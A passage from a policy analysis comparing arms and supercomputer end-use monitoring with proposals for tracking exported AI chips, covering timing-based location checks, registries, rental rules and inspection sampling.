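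Part of the improvement came from removing weapons from the list. When Ukraine reports that its forces have fired or lost a missile, the American office marks it inactive, and it no longer counts as overdue. In 2022 and 2023, Ukraine did not record the serial numbers of the Javelin and Stinger missiles it fired. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and no one had inventoried 91 percent of those since they arrived. The inspector general concluded that Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them. This is likely, given the scale of the fighting, but inspectors cannot confirm it because any missiles that were fired have been destroyed.

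Self-reporting also depends on the government being accurate and honest. In late 2023, Ukraine reported that it still had 421 items it had listed as lost, destroyed or used. Those mistakes did no harm, but a dishonest officer could sell a missile and record it as fired. Hiding a sale this way would be harder with chips, because officials could require a data center to hand over its broken ones.

DSCA's current rules include some protection. An authorized American representative must count every sensitive item before it enters a war zone where the special rules apply. The database also labels items that only the foreign government has counted as "Observed by Partner Nation", so readers know no American has confirmed the count.

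In 2024, the database still had no inventory data for 30 percent of the weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine. The State Department had to approve each transfer, but it had no agreement with the Defense Department to notify the embassy offices in the sending and receiving countries. A chip registry would have similar gaps if the agency that approved a resale did not tell whoever kept the records.

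Monitoring got worse in Israel while it was improving in Ukraine. In November 2024 the Defense Department had records for only 44 percent of the sensitive items in Israel, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza (Noury, 2025, *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*). Investigators blamed staffing limits and wartime conditions. Officials also could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already put much of the equipment into use. War explains some of the gaps in both countries, but Ukraine's figures improved during heavy fighting, so better procedures can make a large difference.

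### What happens to reports of misuse

An embassy official who finds a possible violation must report it to the State Department, which investigates. If a government has substantially broken its promises, the law can bar it from receiving more American arms.

By February 2025 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) had listed 158 possible violations, of which 105 were closed and 53 were open. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. Some incidents may be as minor as the wrong lock on a door, so the low number alone does not prove a failure. The bigger problem is that State could not show how it had judged the other incidents. For 76 of the 158, the list had no information about the status or findings of State's investigation.

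Some of the neglected cases were serious. In 2022 the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The list included the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official did not remember a report that a terrorist group had received an American military vehicle. Kathi Lynn Austin, an arms-trafficking expert, told The Intercept (2025) that the findings were "really shocking".

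The State Department had no written procedure for these investigations, and its manual did not assign them to any office. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which include setting deadlines and recording decisions.

The officials who do the checking also have to get along with the buyer, and better procedures may not solve this second problem. The embassy offices both manage and monitor arms transfers. A Defense Department official said that staff might not report poorly secured night vision devices for fear of upsetting relations with the country. State also has reasons to avoid a dispute with an ally. GAO looked closely at 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the investigations were open. State does sometimes act, and in one case it paused security aid after an unauthorized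 transfer. Nvidia's staff would face a similar conflict of interest if they had to report a large customer.

### Knowing where weapons are but not how they are used

Critics also object that Golden Sentry counts weapons without checking how governments use them. A missile can pass every yearly count before its owner fires it at civilians. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to detect unauthorized use.

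The Defense Department has said it is "not feasible" to monitor how weapons are used in operations, according to a statement by three members of Congress (Vote Smart, *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State to Improve*). The department cited the number of weapons, a lack of staff, limited access to combat zones and the danger to its personnel.

That is a good reason not to send inspectors to the front line. Counting weapons also serves one of the program's main purposes, keeping advanced technology from adversaries and portable missiles from terrorists, because for that officials mainly need to know where the weapons are. But the law also requires monitoring to give reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that governments use American arms only for the agreed purposes, and an inventory can't provide that. GAO recommended in 2022 that the Defense Department evaluate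 whether Golden Sentry meets this standard, and the department had not finished the evaluation by December 2025.

Officials can learn about misuse in other ways. At least 12 of the incidents on DSCA's list came from news reports or social media, and in 2023 State set up a process for examining reports that American weapons had harmed civilians. These methods work because people witness airstrikes. They would be much less useful for AI chips, because people outside a data center can't see who is renting its computing power or what they are doing with it.

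## Inspecting supercomputers exported in the 1990s

In November 1997 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to visit every high-performance computer that American companies shipped to 50 countries of concern. This is the closest precedent for tracking exported AI chips. Officials verified 27 percent of the machines in the first year and reported no problems, but they reached only one of the 191 sent to China. By 2004 ordinary desktop computers were faster than some of the machines the law originally covered.

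### The loosening of 1996

American export rules ranked computers by MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer's real speed also depends on other factors, such as how quickly it fetches data from memory. In 1992 exporters needed a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the Commerce Department raised the limit to 1,500, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

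In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided the world into four tiers, with a different limit for each.

| Tier | Examples | License needed above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canada, Western Europe, Japan | No license needed |
| 2 | South America, Southeast Asia, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
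| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Almost all sales banned |

Sellers exporting machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries now had to judge for themselves whether the buyer was civilian. Harold Johnson of GAO told senators that this could be very difficult in China (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). He reported that the government approved 395 licenses for such computers in 1995 and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, exporters sent 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licenses.

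The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which predicted that by 1997 computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widely available to control. Johnson objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this. GAO found that sales abroad were dominated by subsidiaries of American companies, which had to follow American rules.

### Sarov and Changsha

Russia soon took advantage of the change. The United States had refused several times to approve computers for Russian nuclear work. Russia then reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the license rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. American officials first demanded the machines back, but after two years of negotiations they agreed that Russia could instead move them to a new commercial computing center in the same town.

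A Chinese case looked more like today's chip diversion. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research facility run by the Chinese military. The machine was back in the United States by November.

Congress responded that month by adding two requirements to the annual defense law. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department had to visit every such machine after it arrived, whether or not the sale had needed a license.

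### Ten days to object

The notice gave officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the government's arms control agency ten days to examine a sale. If any of them objected, the exporter had to apply for a license. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports the outcomes of the 938 notices exporters sent between February 1998 and March 1999.

| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| Agencies allowed the sale without a license | 828 |
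| Commerce returned the notice as incomplete | 9 |
| Agencies objected, then approved a license | 16 |
| Agencies objected, then denied a license | 6 |
| Agencies objected, and Commerce returned the application without a decision | 79 |

Returning an application blocked the sale, so the process stopped up to 85 sales, or 9 percent of those proposed. The true number may be lower because Commerce had no system for noticing when an exporter applied again, and some buyers had canceled their orders for other reasons. In some cases the exporter withdrew the application and sold the same customer computers just below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a license. GAO does not say how many exporters did this. These customers got weaker computers, as the rule intended, but could link several together.

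Agencies also objected to nine sales to buyers who had already received American supercomputers without a license. GAO took this as a sign that the notices worked. Commerce replied that the nine amounted to only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. Four of the nine objections are weak evidence for GAO's view, because they came from sanctions on India after its nuclear tests of May 1998 and do not show that the earlier sales were mistakes. The four Chinese cases are stronger evidence, since officials feared that universities and telecommunications companies would pass the machines to the military.

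Reviewing a notice was much easier than arranging a visit. Officials in Washington could examine every proposed sale and stop a bad one before the computer left the country.

### What inspectors recorded

Teams of two agents flew from the United States for two or three weeks at a time and visited several buyers on each trip. Commercial officers at American embassies did other checks. In fiscal 1998 the teams went to Russia twice and to Israel, Egypt and India once each, but not to China.

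Inspectors had to record the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it. If the buyer had resold it, the inspectors had to get its new address and a contact there. They asked what the machine did, who could use it remotely and for what purpose. They also looked for signs that the owner was hiding something, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial office, or links to the armed forces or a weapons program.

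A favorable rating meant that an inspector had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of its sale.

### A perfect score for the machines within reach

By the time Commerce reported to Congress on the law's first year, its officials had completed 104 checks on 390 exported machines. All 104 were favorable.

| Destination | Machines exported | Machines verified | Share verified |
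|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Of the 286 unverified machines, 190 were in China, and officials had no prospect of seeing 187 of those. If a tenth of the machines in China had gone to the military, about 5 percent of all 390 exports would have been diverted, and inspectors would still have reported no diversion among the machines they checked.

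The machines that officials could not inspect were probably riskier than those they could, because a buyer who planned to pass a computer to a weapons laboratory would prefer to receive it in a country that barred inspectors. A clean record in Israel and India is therefore weak evidence about what happened in China.

Commerce's way of counting its checks also raised the favorable share. One visit revealed that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of American rules. Commerce opened an investigation and classed the check as unfinished, so it left both computers out of the 104. Including them would have lowered the favorable share to 98 percent, which is still high, but the results would then have shown that the checks had found an apparent diversion.

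### China's conditions for a visit

China refused all visits before June 1998, citing its sovereignty. That ruled out checks on 105 computers that had arrived since the law took effect. In June the two governments reached an arrangement, which Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, describes in later testimony to the Senate. It was not legally binding, and its terms favored China:

- China could decline any American request.
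- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check.
- American officials could attend only if China invited them.
- China would decide when a check took place.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

The last condition meant that a buyer could wait seven months and then move the machine without fear of a visit.

American delay also kept Commerce from checking some computers. China allowed visits only to computers with a Chinese end-user certificate, an official document about the buyer. Commerce did not require exporters to obtain one until 1999, for machines shipped after February 11. By then, another 82 computers had reached China without certificates, making up 44 percent of the 187 that Commerce could not check.

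Commerce told GAO that asking to see these computers would be futile and a poor use of its limited staff. GAO answered that the law required the visits anyway. Commerce was probably right that China would have refused, but the law gave China little reason to agree, because a refusal did not stop further sales. In 1999, a House committee led by Christopher Cox proposed that the United States lower the performance limits on computers sold to China if China did not cooperate. The Clinton administration agreed that officials needed to see how buyers used licensed computers, but that July it announced higher limits for China and the rest of tier 3.

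### Seeing a computer without knowing its use

Even a successful visit confirmed little more than the computer's location. Energy Department officials told GAO that a user could easily conceal what a computer was doing. Johnson testified that investigators could find out by examining its data, but that this would be costly and intrusive and would require experts.

Legitimate and forbidden uses often needed the same equipment. Studies for the Commerce and Defense Departments estimated that weather forecasting and modeling the effects of blasts on underground structures both required about 20,000 to 22,000 MTOPS. An inspector who saw a computer forecasting the weather could not rule out that it had also been used to model a bomb.

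Remote use made inspection harder. A university could keep a computer in the approved room, with the right serial number, and give a military laboratory a password. Inspectors asked about remote access, but they mostly had to trust the answer. One standard license condition barred buyers from connecting a machine to a wide-area network without permission, but it did not cover the many computers that exporters shipped without a license.

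The same gap exists for AI chips that people rent through the cloud. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to bring such remote access under export controls, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Ordinary computers catch up

As computers improved, the government kept raising the level at which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a license.

| Announced | License needed above |
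|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the level that had required a personal visit in 1998. Keeping the original threshold would have been impractical, because American officials would have had to inspect office computers across 50 countries.

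Buyers could also build a powerful system by linking ordinary computers that needed no license into a cluster, where each worked on part of the same problem. Johnson pointed out that the operating software was available on the internet, although buyers still needed specialized programs to solve complex problems. MTOPS measured one machine at a time, so it did not capture a cluster's combined power. By early 2001, GAO and two expert groups had called for the government to drop MTOPS.

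GAO accepted that computing power was spreading but doubted that the government had chosen its new limits well. Officials based the 1999 increase on the chips that Intel expected to have on the market a year later, not on actual sales. They also agreed that foreign armed forces could use the newly released machines for tasks such as aircraft design and submarine detection. Officials released the machines because they considered them impossible to control, but they had not defined what made a machine impossible to control.

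GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) recommended that the Defense Department study how countries of concern might use these computers. The department replied that it had already considered national security, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO also suggested examining whether manufacturers could modify exported machines to prevent buyers from upgrading them past the limit, but the agencies never did.

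The computer industry argued that strict limits would hand sales to foreign competitors and leave American companies with less money for research. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, only about 3 percent of its worldwide exports of such goods. Most models no longer needed a license by then, so this figure can't show how much the earlier limits had cost American companies.

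The inspection requirement covered fewer computers as export controls loosened. In October 1999 Congress let the threshold for inspections rise whenever the threshold for export notices did. Even so, a Commerce official testified in January 2002 that about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers no longer advanced enough to control. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements, and they were still law in January 2006. By then, rising thresholds had exempted many of the original machines from inspection.

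### What auditors found in 2004 and 2008

Commerce also made visits to check on other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined these checks for fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Commerce had approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern and completed checks on 428, or about 6 percent. Officials rated 82 percent of these checks favorable.

In 62 of the favorable checks, no government official had seen the item, and without those checks the favorable share falls to about 68 percent. Agents who visited a Russian importer of thermal cameras, for example, found that all but one of the cameras were out in the field for demonstrations. They accepted the company's word and rated the check favorable. In about a quarter of all checks, officials went to the importer's office instead of where the customer used the goods.

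Almost every license came with conditions on how the buyer could use the item, but only five of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a written copy of them. When asked for its license conditions, one Indian company produced its sales contract. Three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that accounted for 89 percent of the checks.

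An unfavorable check also had limited consequences. Commerce put 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 unfavorable checks worldwide, but those companies could still get licenses. Officials said no closed enforcement case had begun with a check. Commerce argued that GAO expected too much from visits, which were only one source of information. That is a fair point about enforcement, but Commerce's own guidance called the visits the first line of defense once goods had left the country.

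Access had improved in some places. Russia and Hong Kong let American officials check what they wanted, and India opened all the sites they requested in May 2003. China still limited the number of visits each year.

GAO's 2008 review covered the Validated End-User program, which let approved companies in China receive certain goods without individual licenses. According to the review's title, as listed in GlobalSecurity.org's *Special Weapons Reports*, problems with the program might limit Commerce's ability to ensure that chipmaking equipment was used as intended. In September 2025 Commerce published a rule revoking authorizations under the program in China.

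### End-use checks today

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which now does this work, completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Of these, 1,786 took place after shipment and 54 before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

Export control officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. There were 11 such officers in 2025, according to a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, so each averaged nearly 150 checks a year, or about three a week. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS planned to increase the number to 30. By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, according to the bureau head's testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

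Commerce's trade staff also do some checks, although promoting American exports is a large part of their job. In a review of gun exports, GAO found that BIS had given them no guidance to ensure they were qualified and impartial.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus. Officials rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable, and 94 "unverified" because they could not complete the check, for example when the buyer would not cooperate or they could not find the business. These results are more informative than the 1998 score because they now include unfinished checks.

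The records behind the ratings were often incomplete. Auditors examined 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in the official database. For seven of those, staff could not find any documents, not even the inspector's report. The analysts who chose the targets searched millions of shipping records, largely by hand. One looked back 12 months for suspicious shipments, and another five years.

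Follow-up was slow too. BIS is supposed to put a buyer on its watch list within days of an unverified check, but it took more than a year to add 23 of the 94 buyers and never added 15. One company in Hong Kong had ignored a request for a visit and had no office there. The inspector recommended naming it on the public list of unverified buyers, but nobody at BIS nominated it.

Auditors estimated that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year. BIS objected that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its authority or pose little risk. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how well BIS covers sensitive technology. But BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, which would have produced a more useful figure.

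China now permits at least some visits. In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) published an audit of whether BIS made its checks in China and Hong Kong on time. Officers there check less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. BIS has tried to deter refusals. In October 2022 it announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the buyer on the public unverified list, and after another 60 days it could move to cut the buyer off from most controlled American goods. Under the 1998 arrangement, a Chinese refusal carried no such automatic penalty for the buyer.

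BIS does not publish the cost of a check, but its budget allows a rough estimate. Its enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, or about $408,000 per position. If an officer abroad costs the same and makes 147 checks a year, each check costs about $2,800. Overseas posts probably cost more, and the estimate leaves out the analysts who choose the targets. Even at three times the estimate, a check would cost less than one H100 chip did in 2023. BIS has asked Congress to raise the unit's budget to $301 million in fiscal 2027, which would pay for 370 more positions, including the 40 overseas.

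## What makes AI chips easier or harder to trace

AI chips are easier to check than almost anything else governments track, because a chip can respond to a query over a network from the other side of the world, and a cryptographic key inside it can prove which chip is responding. In 1998, an American official who wanted to check on an exported supercomputer had to fly to it. But AI chips are harder to trace in other ways, because most resale happens outside American territory, many chips end up in a country that can refuse visits, and people can use chips remotely without possessing them.

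### Few makers and a high price

The few foundries that make AI chips are a tighter choke point than the smelters in the mineral trade, but registering chips at the foundry works only if the foundry knows who its customers really are. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the foundry TSMC. That figure is over four times Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, though the two counts may cover different kinds of chip. A registry would have listed Huawei's chips under the front companies' names, much as ore from a militia's mine can reach an audited smelter with a valid tag.

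Foundries already had to presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers were restricted data-center chips. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways they can show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

AI chips are also easier to trace because they are expensive enough to justify the cost of checking them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is about $30,000 per chip, more than ten times the estimated cost of a BIS check, and a single visit can cover thousands of chips. The closest precedent is exported missiles, which are valuable enough for officials to count one by one every year.

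But a high price also attracts smugglers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. On a sale of that size, even a small margin would pay for shell companies and false paperwork.

### Checking chips by timing their replies

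Mobile phones are the closest precedent for a product that can identify itself remotely, but an AI chip can also sign its replies with its secret key.

In a timing check, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a query and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Because no signal travels faster than light, a smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not closer.

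CSET's study *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026, compared this method with the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained the results to Tavenner. The study covered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation using satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or timing. It concluded that only in-person inspections and timing-based geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

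Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing, but IAPS considers timing harder to falsify. Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a dishonest owner could stage a video or generate it with AI.

In CSET's cost simulations, inspectors' visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. All the scenarios came from the same model, so a flaw in it could affect them all. Still, the result is easy to believe, because each visit takes an inspector's time, while a server that can query one chip can query thousands more at little extra cost.

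CSET would keep inspection visits as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicions. Avellar likewise suggests starting with timing checks, then sending an inspector or asking for a video if something looks wrong. Under the 1997 supercomputer law, by contrast, inspectors went to every machine.

Timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET finding reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not enough to reliably distinguish two neighboring data centers. The checks also show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Hidden trackers partly fill that gap, and Reason reports that they have been placed in shipments from Dell and Supermicro, among others.

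Chips that don't respond are the harder problem. Unlike an erased iPhone, an AI chip works without contacting its maker. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled to China, or it may be broken, switched off or in storage. If 1 percent of a million chips were in storage or under repair on a given day, 10,000 legitimate chips would not respond. Owners would therefore have to report chips that are out of use, as some places require for lost guns and disused radioactive sources.

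### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. Another device in the permitted country could then use the key to answer in the chip's place, and its response time would look right.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences between chips of the same model, instead of by a stored key. These differences are much harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. Diamond companies can recognize large rough stones in a similar way, and AI chips are also expensive enough to justify the effort.

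Small tests can't show how well fingerprints would work on millions of chips that age and run at different temperatures. If the method failed to recognize one legitimate chip in 1,000, each round of checks on a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms. Retesting those chips would help only if the errors were random, because a chip whose fingerprint had changed with age would keep failing.

### Small chips in large clusters

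A chip is small enough to carry in a bag, like a diamond or a radioactive capsule. But it is of little use for training a large AI model until someone installs it in a server and connects it to thousands of others. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation weighs about 130 kilograms, and 10,000 H100s with their servers draw more than 10 megawatts. A data center of that size is hard to hide, but American officials who found one in China would not know from that alone whose chips were inside.

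Clusters helped buyers get around the controls of the 1990s, but they can now help with tracking. Servers in a cluster constantly exchange messages, so each can confirm that its neighbors are still there. According to an expert in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a smuggler would have to move the whole group together to keep those confirmations going. The expert calls this less intrusive than satellite tracking because it shows that the machines are together without showing exactly where they are.

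This method would catch someone who removed servers from a working data center, but not someone who diverted them before they were installed at the declared site, as alleged in the Supermicro case.

Small buyers are also hard to spot. The 56 chips that Kondi found would fill only seven eight-chip servers, and the sellers had bundled them into much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry, so even small purchases can matter, though they add little to China's total computing power. The smuggled chips in the estimate that CSET cites amount to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

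### Routes through other countries

Kondi used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three ways that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

| Route | Evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes | At least 56 chips, July 2025 to January 2026 | $1.7 million |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China | 50 shipments, 2023 to 2025 | About $13.4 million |
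| Importers with unclear owners | Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware, 2022 to 2025 | $4.6 billion |

The last figure covers everything Megaspeed reportedly imported, and nobody has shown how much of it, if any, went to China. Kondi is concerned that some of the company's ultimate owners may have Chinese ties.

The 50 shipments averaged $268,000 each, about the price of one eight-chip server. The first two routes together total about $15 million, or 0.6 percent of the $2.5 billion in servers at issue in the Supermicro case. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named, so the count would have missed shipments whose customs forms just listed "servers". The study is therefore more useful for learning how chips travel than for estimating their number.

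These routes resemble the trade in Congolese coltan, which smugglers take to Rwanda and sell as local ore. In both trades, a neighboring country's lawful business hides the smuggling. Chips are easier to trace than ore in one way, because an investigator who recovers a chip can read its number even after a dealer has mixed it with others. But American police rarely get that chance. In an AI Frontiers article, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says BIS has no reliable way to know where exported chips end up.

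Reselling chips through middlemen leaves the same gap in the records as private gun sales. In 2025 CNAS proposed closing this gap by making companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. CNAS believes BIS could require this under its existing powers. The notices would form something close to a registry, more complete than the records American gun dealers keep. A dishonest middleman could still fail to report the last sale, so officials would have to check the notices against the chips' actual locations.

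BIS has so far relied more on licenses. Its November 2026 rule requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many buyers that have American parent companies. India is not on the list, although Kondi found shipments passing through it and the chips in the Russian deal went through an Indian company. Smugglers could move to countries with looser rules, as illegal drug makers did after controls on cold medicine.

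### Chips already sold

Chips sold before a registry starts are missing from its records, much as undeclared nuclear material is missing from inspectors' records. Nvidia's own tracking tool suggests that much work remains before AI chips can be traced reliably.

The tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. It uses server data and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed an early November 2026 Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

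Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia did not set a starting date for the new requirement or explain what would happen to companies that refuse. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a shell company posing as an ordinary business could avoid it.

The tool is also limited to newer chips. Voltgrid News reports that the signed self-reports behind it work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Many chips already in use are older. Older hardware may still be capable of timing checks, which researchers have demonstrated on H100s, according to Transformer. IAPS also thinks that software alone could add such checks to chips. But the owner has to install the software, and the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to.

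Rapid obsolescence partly solves the problem of untracked chips already in circulation. A caesium source can stay dangerous for more than a century, but an H100 loses much of its value within years as faster chips replace it. If officials started tracking every new chip now, the untracked ones would matter less each year. But owners may stop keeping records of old chips, as they do for disused radioactive sources. A control based on a performance limit also soon needs revising, as the supercomputer rules did.

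### A government that can refuse, and chips of its own

American inspectors can't examine smuggled chips in China unless the Chinese government agrees to a visit. The nearest precedents are Iran since June 2025 and China in 1998, when it refused visits to supercomputers. Timing checks don't need the host government's permission, but a government that wanted to protect the chips could block the queries or help the chips' owners falsify the replies.

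The Chinese government's demand for American chips is less clear than it used to be. According to *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Chinese companies clearly want the chips, but their government seems willing to make them wait.

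Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the American decision to allow H200 sales to China does not appear to have slowed China's effort to replace American AI technology. Beijing may be protecting its own chip industry. The decision also complicates enforcement. If some H200s are in China lawfully, officials who find one there can't tell whether it was smuggled until they identify the individual chip and its approved buyer. A registry by serial number would therefore be more useful than under a complete ban.

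Chips designed and made in China would never enter an American registry, much as privately made guns have no dealer's record to trace. Huawei allegedly used front companies to buy from TSMC, which suggests that Chinese factories could not supply everything it wanted at the time. If they eventually can, even perfect tracking of American chips will do much less to limit China's computing power.

### Renting instead of smuggling

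A chip can stay in its approved data center, pass every location check and still be used by a forbidden customer. Supercomputer inspectors had the same problem in the 1990s. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with Chinese ties. CSET lists this problem among the limits of timing checks.

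American rules generally permitted such rentals until November 19, 2026, when a new rule took effect. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export limits. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a license.

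The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. That equals roughly 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's later B200s. As chips improve, a data center will be able to rent out fewer and fewer of them without exceeding the limit, unless BIS raises it as it did with supercomputers.

The closest precedent for enforcing the rule is the logbook of cold-medicine buyers, which methamphetamine makers got around by recruiting more people to buy. A Chinese company could similarly rent smaller amounts from several providers. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers, but unconnected providers would each stay below the limit. However, while cold tablets work just as well when bought from several shops, chips spread across unconnected data centers are much less efficient for training a single large model.

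Providers also have to know who their customers really are. Avellar recommends checking customers' descriptions of their business against public records and searching company filings for hidden owners. Megaspeed's ownership shows how difficult that can be. A location tracker cannot identify a customer, so a government that wants to control rentals needs customer records as well as chip records.

### How many chips to inspect

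Random inspections could reveal a fairly low level of smuggling without checking many chips. Suppose companies have exported 1,000,000 chips and 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, are missing. As with the cans of plutonium, the calculation starts with the chance that inspectors find every chip they look for. For n randomly chosen chips, that chance is about 0.99^n, which falls to 10 percent at n = 230. So 230 inspections give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

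| Missing chips out of 1,000,000 | Random inspections for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 22,800 |

At an estimated $2,800 each, 230 inspections would cost about $640,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed eight times as many checks in fiscal 2025, on goods of all kinds.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can select and reach every chip. To select chips at random, officials need a complete registry, and getting access to the chips is harder. Suppose 50,000 of the million chips are listed at sites inspectors can't visit, including 8,000 of the 10,000 missing chips. If inspectors pick all 230 from the other 950,000, their chance of finding a missing one falls from 90 to 38 percent. They would do better to pick from the full million and treat a refusal as a failed check. About 11 or 12 of the 230 picks would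 then be chips at the closed sites, which would direct inspectors to the sites where most of the missing chips are listed.

Finding a missing chip is also much easier than estimating how many are missing. If two of the 230 chips were missing, the total number missing could plausibly be between about 1,000 and 31,000. To estimate that total to within 2,000, inspectors would have to check roughly 9,500 chips, five times the number of checks BIS now does in a year.

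Officials already know that smuggling happens, so they mainly need to find out which buyers are responsible. A sample of 230 chips would lead them to two or three buyers. Timing checks are appealing largely because they could cover all million chips.

### Objections to tracking

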